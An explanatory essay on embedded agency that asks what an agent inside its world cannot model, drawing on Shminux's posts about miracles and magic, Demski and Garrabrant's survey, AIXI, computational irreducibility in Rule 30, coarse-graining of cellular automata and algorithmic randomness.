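# What an agent inside the world cannot model: randomness, unanalysable regularities and self-reference

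## What does it mean for an agent to be part of the world it models?

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are physical parts of the world they model and act on. People, bacteria and robots are all embedded agents. Each has to predict the world using a small part of it, such as a brain or a memory chip, which raises the question of what the agent cannot model. The subject draws on computer science, physics and philosophy, and belongs to agent foundations, a field in which researchers look for mathematical accounts of what an agent is and how it should reason.

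In a short post from around 2025, Shminux, a writer on the online forum LessWrong, suggested that much of the world may be truly random. An agent inside the world could never understand those parts, and they would look to it like miracles, things that pop up "without any observable cause". Other parts may be regular in a way that the agent cannot analyse. Those would look like magic, because the agent would know how to produce the effect but have no rational explanation for it. Shminux thinks it is an open empirical question whether our world contains either, and that neither would require a god or dualism, the view that mind and matter are two basic kinds of thing.

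Shminux's reasoning starts from a world that simply exists, with no "Platonic" laws of physics behind it, though whether laws exist outside minds is disputed. The world contains reasonably durable patterns, and it is sometimes useful to describe one of them as an agent. Someone who looked inside such an agent in the right way might find a miniature universe, a poor copy of the whole or, more likely, of some tiny part of it. Such agents are common and exist at many levels. The features their models share are roughly what people call the laws of physics.

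The most important step in the argument is that agents exist at all. Shminux has argued elsewhere that this is a very strong constraint on what the world can be like, because some large-scale features of the world have to show up inside an incredibly small part of it. A bacterium captures such features with something like "find the sugar gradient and swim up it", and physicists do so with quantum field theory. Neither could last in a world without such exploitable order. But this only shows that the world is somewhat predictable from the inside, not that it is predictable all the way through, which leaves room for miracles and magic.

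### Models, laws and the view from outside

A model here is a structure inside the agent that the agent uses to predict some part of the world. It can be very crude. In an earlier post, *Physics has laws, the Universe might not* (2018), Shminux gives the example of a caveman who has noticed that a rock falls when he lets go of it. The schoolbook rule that objects accelerate downward at 9.81 metres per second squared, absent other forces, is also a model, and so is the equation of general relativity that relates the curvature of spacetime to the matter and energy in it.

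Shminux defines a law as a model that an observer can reuse in similar but slightly different circumstances. Having a law is therefore the same as being able to keep making predictions with one model. Those predictions need only be accurate enough for the observer making them.

One commenter on *Physics has laws, the Universe might not* asked what "predictable" means. It could mean that most of the predictions people actually made with a law came true, or that most of the predictions they might have made would have come true. The second seems closer to what we want from a law, but it's hard to explain "would have" without appealing to laws again. Shminux offered the definitions only as a first approximation, which is enough for asking what a model leaves out.

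The usual contrast to an agent that models the world from the inside is Laplace's demon, an imagined observer outside the world who knows its whole state and can compute everything that follows. Given the position and velocity of every ball on a frictionless billiard table, the demon can list every later collision.

Shminux describes the demon a little differently, as a being who sees past, present and future all at once and so has no use for reasons or laws. Another commenter objected that this describes a god who sees all of time, whereas Laplace's demon has only a snapshot and must work out the rest. I think this distinction matters because randomness affects the two beings differently.

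If the next coin flip doesn't follow from the present state of the world, the calculating demon can predict it no better than a person can. So an agent may be unable to predict a random event for reasons unrelated to its size or its place inside the world.

### Compression

An agent much smaller than its world cannot store a full copy of it, so its model has to be shorter than what it describes. A thing is compressible when it has a description much shorter than a full listing. The string "01" repeated a million times is two million digits long, but the instruction "print 01 a million times" fits on one line. Mathematicians can prove by counting that a record of a million fair coin flips, though only half as long as that string, almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

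Kolmogorov complexity measures this as the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given string. For the repeated "01" that might be a few hundred bits, and for the coin flips it will be close to a million. The length depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, however long the string is.

Most useful models are also lossy, meaning they drop some detail. A compressed photograph keeps the faces but loses the grain. The caveman's rule about rocks covers their falling but leaves out their colour, their weight and the sound they make when they land.

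Shminux's two cases, miracles and magic, look different in these terms. A run of coin flips is an example of the miracle case. An agent can record the flips afterwards, but it has no model shorter than the record, and the record doesn't help it predict the next flip. Magic is harder to classify. Suppose a certain word opens a certain kind of door every time anyone speaks it. The rule "say the word and the door opens" is short, reliable and reusable, so it is already a law by Shminux's own definition. Magic must then lack something other than predictability, presumably an account of why the word works in terms of other things the agent understands. Shminux doesn't say what sort of account would be enough.

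Shminux proposed taking a sequence of random numbers as a toy universe and looking for anything like laws inside it. A commenter replied that even this universe has a short description, that every string of the given length is equally likely, which in effect serves as its laws. That description covers the whole set of possible strings, but the particular string that came up still takes about as many bits to describe as it has digits. Another commenter made what seems the better point, that whether a world has laws when viewed from outside is a different question from whether its inhabitants can observe them. For example, a short program could generate a world in which no inhabitant would ever find a pattern.

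### Alexei and Emmy

Shminux's post covers only two cases, randomness and unanalysable regularity. Self-reference comes from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems that arise when theorists try to describe agents that live inside their environments. It occurs when the thing an agent has to model includes the agent itself, its model or its prediction. In a simple case, an economist publicly forecasts a bank run, and the forecast sends people to the bank.

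Demski and Garrabrant, who wrote the survey at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explain the problem with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He can also hold the entire game in his head. If the game is deterministic and he knows which game it is, he can work out what any sequence of button presses would do. If he doesn't know which game it is, he can store every game it could be and rule out the ones that don't fit what he sees. He doesn't need to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

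The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised a mathematical version of Alexei called AIXI. At each step, AIXI sends its environment an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. AIXI isn't told what the environment is, so it considers every computer program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far. It gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus the program's length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another counts for about a thousandth as much. For each possible course of action, it works out how much reward each program would deliver, multiplies that by the program's weight, and adds up the results. It then takes the first step of the course with the highest total. Kolmogorov complexity is based on the same preference for short programs.

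Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment. But AIXI is uncomputable, meaning that no computer could carry out its calculation in full. Every world that AIXI considers is computable, so none of them could contain AIXI.

Emmy, the second character, lives in the world she is trying to affect. Demski and Garrabrant list four ways this changes her situation. She has no well-defined inputs and outputs, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. They warn against treating these as separate problems. A world sufficiently larger than Emmy, for instance, might contain a second copy of her, running the same code after the same experiences. It is then unclear whether her decision controls one body or two, so her output is no longer well defined.

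Emmy's size connects her to Shminux's poor-fidelity models. Standard Bayesian learning begins with a large collection of possible worlds and discards those that conflict with what you observe, much as Alexei does with his games. Demski and Garrabrant say that Emmy can't store even one accurate, detailed candidate, so she will need another kind of reasoning. This seems a little hasty, because a description of a world as repetitive as the "01" string would fit into a very small agent. A good deal therefore depends on how compressible the world is and on what the agent has to do with the description.

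Her other difficulty would remain even if she had plenty of memory. Emmy's own action is one more fact about the world. Suppose she can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. To compare the two, she might ask how likely each outcome is given that she takes the five. The usual formula divides the probability that she takes the five and gets that outcome by the probability that she takes the five. But if Emmy knows herself well enough to be certain that she'll take the ten, both probabilities are zero. Zero divided by zero is undefined, so she can't use the formula to work out what would happen if she took the five. Alexei doesn't have this problem because his choices aren't part of the game he is modelling.

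### Cartesian agents and dualism

Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei and AIXI "dualistic". "Cartesian" is a safer name, because "dualistic" is easy to confuse with dualism about the mind. A Cartesian agent is an idealised agent that stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. People often assume this separation to make a model tractable, without holding any view about the mind. For example, a programmer who writes a chess engine treats it as something outside the board that receives positions and returns moves, while knowing that it runs on a physical chip that can be damaged.

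Someone who believes in an immaterial mind can also accept that human beings learn about the world through small, fallible brains, and that the Cartesian agent is a bad description of how people get by. Showing that we are more like Emmy than like Alexei therefore doesn't settle whether dualism is true. Shminux uses "dualism" in its metaphysical sense when saying that miracles and magic wouldn't require it. The claim is that a world with only one basic kind of thing could contain both.

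## How much of its world can such an agent model?

*Embedded World-Models*, a chapter of the survey that Demski and Garrabrant wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that Emmy can never have a complete model of her world because an agent "can't fit inside its own head". Emmy is part of her world, so a fully detailed model of it would have to include a fully detailed model of Emmy. That self-model would have to be as big as Emmy, but it is only one of her parts.

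Whether this is right depends on what Emmy wants to know. She might want the laws of her world, meaning the rules by which one state leads to the next. She might want the complete present state, down to the last particle, or the whole history in advance. In a deterministic world the laws and the present state together fix the history, but the three make very different demands on her. The laws can be short even if the world is huge. The complete state may take as much storage as the world itself, and the history takes time to work out even if she already has the laws and the state.

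### Counting states

A world made of 20 switches, each on or off, has 2^20 (1,048,576) possible states. A model with 8 switches has only 256. If every world state corresponds to some model state, then at least one model state must cover 4,096 or more world states (1,048,576 / 256). An agent whose model is in that state can't tell which of those states the world is in. A different encoding doesn't remove this limit, because it can make some of the 256 groups of world states smaller only by making others larger.

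By the same calculation, an 8-bit notebook kept outside the world would do just as badly. Being inside matters because it limits the model's size, since a part of a finite world can't have more switches than the whole. The calculation also makes the argument about Emmy's head more exact. Suppose Emmy has 12 switches, 8 for her model and 4 for her wheels and sensors. She has 4,096 possible states and her model has 256, so some state of the model must cover at least 16 states of Emmy.

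All of this assumes that every combination of switches is possible. Suppose instead that the world always repeats one 8-bit pattern, twice in full and then half of it again. The world then has only 256 possible states, one for each pattern, and an 8-bit model can match it exactly. The agent also has to contain the instruction to repeat the pattern, but that instruction doesn't grow with the world, and 8 bits would still be enough for the pattern in a world with a million switches.

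An agent inside that world would have to be another stretch of the pattern, so such a world is unlikely to contain agents. A world better suited to them would be repetitive in most places and irregular in a few. An agent there could describe the repetitive places briefly and use the rest of its memory for the irregular ones.

### Quines and fractals

Readers on LessWrong have objected that a part can contain an exact description of the whole. One, commenting on Demski and Garrabrant's survey, pointed out that many fractals contain perfect miniature copies of themselves. Another replied that a fractal needs infinitely many points, whereas real computers have finite memory. This reply seems right. A part of an infinite set can have as many members as the whole. For example, there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, because you can pair every whole number with its double. But a fractal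 on a computer screen stops repeating once it gets down to single pixels.

Quines are a better objection because they are finite. A quine is a program that prints its own code. Here is one in English:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction will write out the instruction itself. It contains about half of itself and says to use that half twice. If it contained a full copy of itself, that copy would have to contain another, and so on forever.

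The same trick lets a program use its own text in a calculation. *The expressiveness of quasiperiodic and minimal shifts of finite type* (2018) applies it to a set of tiles that simulates itself, meaning that large blocks of the tiles behave like single tiles from the same set. Each block carries a program that works with its own text. The designer can avoid circularity by writing the program's instructions before knowing its full text.

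So Emmy can have an exact description of her own program. She can also have an exact description of her world's laws and starting state, if the laws are compact and the starting state is simple. Emmy may even take more bits to describe than her world does, just as one particular run of coin flips usually takes more bits to describe than the set of all possible runs. A part can therefore be smaller than the whole in number of pieces and still have a longer description.

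Quines don't help with arbitrary states, though. A robot's program may stay the same for years while its memory fills up with what it has seen. A quine prints its code, but not the current contents of the computer that runs it. If those contents could be almost anything, the counting argument still applies to them. Emmy could know her source code perfectly and still be unable to store a full record of her present state.

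MIRI accepts a good deal of this. In the same chapter, it grants that an agent smaller than its world might have room to store the true physics and the initial conditions, and might know both, but have only enough time to work out their consequences very roughly.

### Computational irreducibility

You can take a shortcut to predict what some processes will do. Pioneer Works' *Picture This* gives the example of an idealised planet orbiting an idealised star. You can use a formula to work out where the planet will be after a million orbits, without tracing each one. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so that finding out what it will do takes about as much work as running it.

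Wolfram's favourite example, Rule 30, runs on a row of black and white cells. A cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns black or white to each of the eight possible combinations, so there are 256 rules, called the elementary cellular automata.

In Rule 30, a cell becomes black if its left neighbour is black and both the cell itself and its right neighbour are white, or if its left neighbour is white and at least one of the other two is black. If 1 stands for black and 0 for white, the first four rows grown from a single black cell are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111. The laws of this world can be written in 8 bits, and its starting state is about as simple as a state can be.

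The pattern still soon looks random. *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) reports 500,025,038 black and 499,974,962 white cells among the first billion in the centre column. *Computational Foundations for the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Wolfram) compares Rule 30 to the digits of π. A fairly simple procedure generates those digits, but no known method finds any regularity in the digits alone.

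Suppose Emmy lives in a Rule 30 world and consists of its cells. Each step of her thinking takes at least one step of the world. If predicting the millionth row takes a million steps of thinking, she can't finish before the row appears, even if she knows the law and the starting state exactly.

Irreducibility rules out shortcuts, but Emmy can still predict an irreducible process if she can compute its steps faster than they happen. If somebody paints Rule 30 on a wall at one row a day, she can work out next year's rows on a laptop the same morning. Irreducibility limits her when she tries to predict her whole world in full detail, or a process that already runs as fast as she thinks.

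Nobody has proved that Rule 30 is irreducible, either. Wolfram says only that it "presumably" is. One question in the prize announcement was whether finding the nth cell of the centre column takes at least on the order of n operations. Running the rule directly takes on the order of n squared cell updates, so even a proof that the answer is yes would not rule out a faster method.

*Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (2023) calls Rule 30 "almost certainly" irreducible and contrasts it with Rule 90, in which a cell becomes black when exactly one of its neighbours is black. Started from a single black cell, Rule 90 produces triangles within triangles, and simple arithmetic on the row number and position gives the colour of any cell. Rule 30 has no such overall structure, but the paper reports some nested structure down the right-hand side of its pattern. So even in Rule 30, an agent that cared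 only about certain cells might need less computation.

### Coarse-graining

People can still predict many things. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram argues that this is because every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", simplifying features that an observer can follow without simulating every detail. Brains rely on these pockets, and a bigger brain could use more of them, but no finite set of concepts would give a complete model. However, even infinitely many pockets might not include anything that people need to know.

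The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked for pockets of this kind. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), they argued that irreducibility seems to rule out prediction only if we insist on perfect detail, which physicists seldom need. They tested this by trying to coarse-grain all 256 elementary rules, that is, to replace each with a rule for a blurred version of its pattern.

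The method works as follows. Divide the row into blocks of N cells, and choose a projection, P, that turns each possible block into one coarse cell. Then look for a coarse rule, g, that keeps up with the original rule, f. For every starting row x, it must satisfy

P(f^N(x)) = g(P(x)).

The left side means running the original rule for N steps and then blurring the result, while the right side means blurring first and then running the coarse rule for one step. If the two always agree, an agent interested only in the blurred picture can ignore the original cells and still predict the picture without error. Israeli and Goldenfeld excluded projections that turn every block into the same colour.

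They succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for instance, produces a complex, random-looking pattern. It turns into Rule 128 when its cells are grouped into blocks of three and each block becomes one coarse cell, which is black only if all three original cells are black. In Rule 128 a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black, so solid black regions shrink at a steady rate until they vanish. The agent can easily predict this blurred future, but it can no longer distinguish between the seven of the eight possible blocks that count as white.

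Two years later, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld examined the detail that is lost. Some of it is irrelevant to long-term behaviour. With blocks of six cells, they could merge two pairs of Rule 146's 64 blocks, because swapping one member of a pair for the other changes only the next few steps. The loss in going from Rule 146 to Rule 128 is more serious. Swapping one "white" block for another can change the original pattern without limit in space and time, although the blurred pattern stays the same. An agent that uses Rule 128 is right about the large black regions but may know nothing about the rest of the pattern.

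Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the agent. Rule 184 is a simple model of one-lane traffic in which a black cell is a car, and a car moves forward if the space ahead of it is empty. With blocks of two, the coarse version has three colours, which correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and jams. It drops the exact position of each car, which matters little to someone deciding when to leave for work. But only some projections satisfy the equation, and the agent has to choose from those.

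The figure of 240 overstates the success a little, because it includes many rules that were simple to begin with and some cases where the coarse model predicts almost nothing. The best test is Rule 110, which can carry out any computation a computer can and was the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew had been proved irreducible. They found that Rule 110 never produces the block 01010, which can appear only in the starting row. If you colour that block black and all other blocks white, the coarse world turns white after one step and stays white. The coarse model is correct, even though Rule 110 is irreducible, but it predicts only that one pattern won't come back.

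They got a better result with a more complicated automaton, which has 14 possible states per cell and can also imitate any other cellular automaton. Its rule has some gaps. When they filled these in a particular way, a four-state coarse version correctly followed three kinds of lasting structure but missed the more complicated activity around them.

Rule 30 is among the 16 failures. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched for every coarse-graining of one elementary rule into another with blocks of up to seven cells. Trying every projection for seven-cell blocks would have taken around 10^27 years, so they wrote a program that abandons a projection as soon as part of it breaks the equation. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, all with blocks of five or six cells, but none for the 16 rules. Whether larger blocks would work is an open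 question.

Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that they ran out of computing power. The rule for a large block has an enormous table of cases, but a short program can generate the table by running the original rule, so the table has low Kolmogorov complexity. In their experiments with randomly chosen automata, tables with lower complexity were easier to coarse-grain. They conclude that almost every cellular automaton has some coarse description at a large enough scale, but their evidence is numerical and they have no proof. Much of that evidence concerns blocks that never recur, as in Rule 110, so it doesn't show that the descriptions would be useful.

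When the American Physical Society reported on the 2004 work, Goldenfeld said that irreducibility was the wrong way to measure complexity. Wolfram called the work a "nice, small paper", useful but not very surprising. Their views seem similar. Irreducibility is about predicting everything, which an agent that has to fit inside its world cannot do.

### Realizability

An agent that relies on blurred models will usually have only hypotheses that are, strictly speaking, false. This is a problem for Bayesian learning, because its strongest guarantees depend on realizability, the assumption that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses and starts with nonzero probability. The assumption can still hold for blurred questions when the coarse-graining is exact, as Rule 128 is for the large black regions of Rule 146. But most models people use are only approximate, even about the things they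 keep.

MIRI points out that one guarantee holds even without realizability. Each hypothesis can be treated as an expert that gives a probability for everything the agent observes. If the agent starts with probability p on an expert, its own probability for the whole run of observations is at least p times the expert's. Taking logarithms shows that the agent's total prediction error, in bits, exceeds the expert's by at most log₂(1/p). For an expert that started with a probability of 1 in 1,024, the limit is 10 bits, however long the run. The agent will therefore predict nearly as well as its best expert, though even that expert may predict poorly.

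For example, suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 75% of the time or that it lands heads 25% of the time. The agent starts with even odds. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by three, and each tail divides them by three. When heads are ahead by ten, the agent gives odds of 59,049 to 1 that the coin favours heads. With a fair coin, tails will sooner or later be ahead by ten, making the agent just as sure of the opposite, and it will keep swinging between the two hypotheses forever.

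For long stretches, the agent will also put the chance of heads at about 75%, when it is really 50%. The guarantee still holds, because the agent's total error never exceeds that of the better hypothesis by more than one bit. But in the long run each hypothesis has an average error of about 1.2 bits per flip, while predicting 50% every time would give only 1. Besides endless swings and unreliable probabilities, MIRI lists bad estimates of averages and hidden quantities, and mistakes about causes.

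The guarantees are weaker for an agent that has to act. AIXI predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor, even in a world that isn't computable. But the existing proofs that it acts well all assume realizability, and MIRI says that nobody knows how well it would do without that assumption. Good predictions might not be enough, because Emmy only observes the results of what she does. A hypothesis could be right about everything she has seen and still be wrong about actions she has never tried.

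Even if Emmy has the true hypothesis, she may be unable to work out what it predicts. Suppose she suspects that some pattern follows Rule 30 from a single black cell, and she sees one cell of its millionth row. To update her confidence by Bayes' rule, she needs the probability of that colour under the hypothesis. But if she hasn't had time to run a million steps, she doesn't know whether Rule 30 makes the cell black or white. MIRI calls this logical uncertainty, uncertainty about what one's own beliefs imply. Standard Bayesian theory doesn't allow for it, because it assumes that an agent already knows all the consequences of each hypothesis.

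## When does randomness look like a miracle?

With enough memory and time, Emmy could work out any row of Rule 30, but neither would help her guess the next flip of a fair coin. In *shminux's shortform*, Shminux imagines a mostly "truly random" universe and says its inhabitants would see the random parts as miracles. That depends on what "random" means, and mathematicians have a definition that applies even to a single string of digits.

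### Algorithmic randomness

A string is algorithmically random if no program much shorter than the string outputs it. Almost all strings are random in this sense.

Take the strings of n binary digits, of which there are 2^n. If we can shorten a string by more than c bits, then some program of at most n − c − 1 bits outputs it. There is one program with no bits, two with one bit, four with two bits and so on, so the number of programs that short is at most

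1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−c−1) = 2^(n−c) − 1.

Each program outputs at most one string, and there are fewer than 2^(n−c) programs shorter than n−c bits. We can therefore shorten fewer than one in 2^c of the 2^n strings of length n by more than c bits. For c = 20, that is fewer than one string in a million. The bound is the same for strings of any length and for any programming language.

Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, apply this to file compression. They cite 13.6% as the best average saving from compression. The chance of shortening a randomly chosen 2,048-bit string by that much is less than 1 in 10^82. Ordinary files often do compress, so they are very unusual strings.

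The usual definition of randomness for infinite sequences comes from the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) explains that he started from the laws of probability theory, such as the law of large numbers, under which the share of heads in an endless run of fair coin flips settles at one half with probability one. Martin-Löf noticed that when mathematicians prove a law of this kind, a program can enclose all the sequences that break it in sets whose probability is as small as we like. He called a sequence random if it breaks no such law.

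*Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, adds that almost every sequence passes all of these tests, and that a sequence passes them all exactly when every opening stretch of it is incompressible. The digits of π fail because a short program can print them.

A random sequence of fair coin flips has stable frequencies. An agent can't predict any single flip, but it can safely predict that heads will make up about half of a long run.

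### Radioactive decay

Physical randomness often works the same way. The half-life of a radioactive substance is the time in which each of its atoms has a 50% chance of decaying. Physicists can observe nothing about an atom that would let them predict when it will decay. An atom that has lasted ten half-lives is no more likely to decay during the next half-life than a newly formed atom of the same substance.

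With a million atoms, we should expect 500,000 to decay in one half-life. If the atoms decay independently, the standard deviation is

√(1,000,000 × ½ × ½) = 500.

About 95% of the time, then, the number will be between 499,000 and 501,000, within 0.2% of the prediction. With only 100 atoms, the standard deviation is 5, or 10% of the expected 50. Calude and Svozil (2019), in *Spurious, Emergent Laws in Number Worlds*, report that the Austrian physicist Franz Exner generalised this in 1908, suggesting that all supposedly exact laws are really probabilistic and become more certain as more individual processes are involved.

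"Half of the atoms decay in each half-life" is short, reusable and accurate enough for most purposes, so it is a law by Shminux's own definition. It leaves out which atoms decayed. A list of them would take about a million bits and would almost certainly be incompressible, but people rarely need it. For example, a doctor calculating a dose of radioactive iodine needs only the decay rate.

No single decay could break such a law, so what it implies about the world is less obvious. Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality*, propose an answer for Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic version of quantum mechanics in which particles always have definite positions. They treat it as a law that the physical state is Martin-Löf random. In a toy model, they show that any experiment with a computable procedure must then produce the usual quantum frequencies.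 An event without an observable cause may therefore still have one, since in a Bohmian world the exact positions of the particles cause every decay, but no agent can know those positions well enough to predict it.

The randomness may even come from the agent's place in the world. Levin (2025) points out that each observer sees only part of the universe, and that in quantum mechanics a part can be more disordered than the whole. For example, two particles can have a definite joint state while each of them, measured alone, behaves like a fair coin. Levin concludes that the choice of observer is the source of the randomness. If so, Laplace's demon would find no randomness, because it looks at the whole universe from outside.

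Random events with a stable rate, such as radioactive decays, are a poor example of the apparent miracles Shminux has in mind. They do fit Shminux's phrase "without any observable cause", but if that were enough, every smoke detector containing radioactive americium would produce thousands of miracles a second. Shminux also says that we would never be able to understand the random parts of the world, and physicists understand radioactive decay rather well.

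### Drifting frequencies and one-off events

Some sequences have no stable frequencies. *Randomness is inherently imprecise* (2021) discusses a definition by the mathematicians Muchnik, Semenov and Uspensky. They call a sequence lawful if some program, given any opening stretch of it, can list a finite number of ways it might continue, leaving out some possibilities but always including the right one. The record of a fair coin's tosses is lawful because, once it is long enough, a program can safely predict that heads will still make up between 49% and 51% of it when it has doubled in length.

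With a lawless sequence, every program of this kind eventually fails. This includes a program that predicts very little, only that the next stretch, a thousand times as long as everything so far, won't be all heads. When that prediction fails, heads make up more than 99.9% of the record. The same prediction about tails also fails, so the share of heads keeps swinging between nearly 100% and nearly 0%.

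An agent couldn't learn a rate in a world that produced a lawless sequence, because every rate would sooner or later be badly wrong. Such a world is much closer to something the agent could never understand. But a fair coin has zero probability of producing a lawless sequence. Lawless sequences are common only in a topological sense, which a game can illustrate. Two players take turns adding digits to a sequence, as many as they like each time. A player who wants the result to be lawless can always make it so, whatever the other player does. We'd therefore expect a lawless sequence from an opponent trying to defeat prediction, and "truly random" is a misleading name for it.

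Lawless drift doesn't quite match the idea of something that just pops up, either, because it would be continual change with no stable long-run statistics. Of the three cases, a one-off event fits Shminux's description best. Suppose a second moon appears for an hour and vanishes, and nothing like it happens before or afterwards. The agent has no frequency to measure and no chance to reuse a model of the event, so it can't have a law of second moons in Shminux's sense.

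Whether an event is one of a kind depends partly on how you describe it, so an agent's concepts affect what it can see as a miracle. The decay of a particular atom at 3:14 on a particular Tuesday happens only once, but it is also a decay, and decays have a stable rate. The second moon can also be described as a strange light in the sky, but strange lights have too little in common for an agent to learn much about moons from their rate.

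An event that an agent sees only once needn't be random. A short-lived agent might see a comet only once, even though the comet follows its orbit as regularly as the Moon does.

Miracles of this kind also need little randomness. If one digit changes in the world that repeats "01" until it has a million digits, the description of that world only needs to add the position of the change. This takes about 20 bits, so the changed world is almost as compressible as the original.

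If all the digits were random to begin with, nobody would notice the change. A miracle has to stand out against an orderly background, so miracles would be hard to find in a mostly random universe. Its inhabitants, who need some order to exist at all, might see miracles only where randomness entered the orderly part.

### Hume and Littlewood

The Scottish philosopher David Hume made the orderly background part of his definition. In *Of Miracles*, he calls a miracle "a violation of the laws of nature" and says that nothing counts as one if it ever happens in the common course of nature. A seemingly healthy man's sudden death is not a miracle, because people have often seen this happen. By the same definition, radioactive decay isn't miraculous, because it happens all the time and no single atom can violate a law that gives it an even chance of decaying within one half-life.

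Hume defines a miracle as a violation of a law, while Shminux defines it as an event to which the agent has no law to apply. The second moon would meet both definitions, since it appears from nowhere and contradicts what astronomers know about moons.

*The Everlasting Check*, a book on Hume's essay, points out that if a law of nature is a true description of a regularity, nothing can violate it, so Hume has ruled out miracles by definition. Shminux's account avoids this problem by treating laws as models inside agents, because an event can contradict even a very well-tested model. But the event is then a miracle only to agents who have that model. A lump of lead floating in the air, to adapt one of Hume's examples, would not be a miracle to someone who had never noticed that lead falls.

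The case of the healthy man also shows that an event can be rare without being miraculous. Littlewood's law is an estimate of how often we should expect rare events. It defines a miracle as an event with great significance and a probability of one in a million. A person who is alert for eight hours a day and notices one event per second will notice 28,800 events a day and a million in just under 35 days, so they should see about one miracle a month (Spurgeon, 2017, *Laws of the Universe (9)*).

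Spurgeon credits the estimate to *A Mathematician's Miscellany*, a 1953 book by the Cambridge mathematician John Littlewood. A contributor to Wikipedia's *Talk:Littlewood's law* couldn't find it there and thinks it came from the physicist Freeman Dyson. Littlewood did make a similar point, quoted in the University of St Andrews' *Quotations J E Littlewood*, that people tend to overestimate improbabilities. He wrote that he would be surprised to hear that his colleague G. H. Hardy, an atheist, had joined a Christian movement called the Oxford Group, but wouldn't put the odds at a million to one. Mathematicians go mad fairly often, he wrote, and such a thing would then be quite likely.

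The figure of one miracle a month is very rough. Most seconds bring nothing that could be significant, and events aren't independent. Even if the assumptions were right, a person would have about a 37% chance of seeing no miracle in a given 35 days. But the estimate shows that a coincidence can be unpredictable and astonishing while coincidences as a whole arrive at a steady rate, much as radioactive decays do.

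Astonishment depends on more than improbability. Any particular sequence of 20 coin flips has a probability of just under one in a million, yet most of them surprise nobody. Twenty heads in a row would, because the sequence has such a short description. Similarly, it is surprising when an old friend rings just after you thought of her, because "the person I was thinking of" is a very short description of the caller. These surprises come from apparent order in a random process, whereas Shminux's miracles are breaks in the order that an agent relies on.

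### Finding order in noise

People easily see order in randomness. In the simulations in O'Reilly's *The inherent clumpiness of randomness*, five darts thrown at random at a square formed a clump 65% of the time, covering no more than a quarter of the square. O'Reilly also guesses that a person looking at a few random darts would almost always find some pattern, such as an S-shape or a dart in every corner.

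In *Order from randomness*, Shminux tried to use this tendency to show how laws might arise in a world without any. Shminux generated a list of 1,024 random numbers between 0 and 1, treated each number's position in the list as its time, and computed the list's power spectrum, which measures how much of the variation comes from slow waves and how much from fast ones. The spectrum was flat, as expected for unrelated numbers.

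Shminux then sorted the numbers from smallest to largest and treated the new order as time. Physicists often link the direction of time to the growth of entropy, a measure of disorder, and Shminux used the size of each number as a crude substitute for entropy. An observer who experienced the numbers in this order would find the world quite predictable, because its only quantity would always increase. After removing the steady upward trend, Shminux found that the power of the remaining fluctuations fell with frequency f roughly as 1/f^1.86, so slow fluctuations were much stronger than fast ones. Random numbers from a physical source of noise gave much the same result.

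Shminux asked readers to explain the exponent, and one reader explained most of it. The gaps between neighbouring numbers in a sorted random list are almost independent. Adding up independent steps produces Brownian motion, the jittery path of a pollen grain in water, whose spectrum falls as 1/f². Shminux's exponent is slightly lower than 2, probably because the list consists of separate points, which makes the fastest waves look a little stronger.

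Another reader felt it was cheating to count every step along the sorted list as the same amount of time, however large the gap between the two numbers. The sorting itself seems a bigger problem. The list has 1,024! possible orders, so sorting it throws away about 8,769 bits of information, and the result is more regular because Shminux removed the irregular part. An observer living in the original sequence still couldn't predict the next number. To experience the numbers in sorted order, the observer would need a physical process that visited them by size, and that process would already be a law.

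Calude and Longo reach a more pessimistic conclusion about patterns in random data. They were responding to Chris Anderson, a former editor of *Wired*, who claimed in 2008 that scientists with enough data could rely on correlations and do without theories. They base their reply partly on a theorem by Bartel van der Waerden. For any number of colours and any length k, every sufficiently long string of those colours contains k equally spaced places of the same colour.

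For two colours and k = 3, nine places are enough. The string 01100110 has eight digits and no three equally spaced digits that match. Adding a 0 puts zeros at places 1, 5 and 9, and adding a 1 puts ones at places 3, 6 and 9. A related theorem by Frank Ramsey implies that any group of six people includes three who all know each other or three who are all strangers to one another.

Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in randomly generated data. These theorems hold for every large enough collection of data, so even random data must contain regularities. Almost all long strings are algorithmically random, by the counting bound. Calude and Longo conclude that most correlations in very large databases are spurious, and that adding data creates more of them.

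They are right that finding a pattern isn't enough to make a prediction. In the example, a pattern appears whichever digit comes next, so it can't help predict that digit. But their conclusion about real databases doesn't follow so easily. Most possible strings are random, but a database of planetary positions is highly compressible because planets follow regular orbits.

The theorem also guarantees very little. A string must have 1,132 digits before it is certain to contain six evenly spaced matching digits, but a random string of that length will usually contain at least 14 evenly spaced matching digits.

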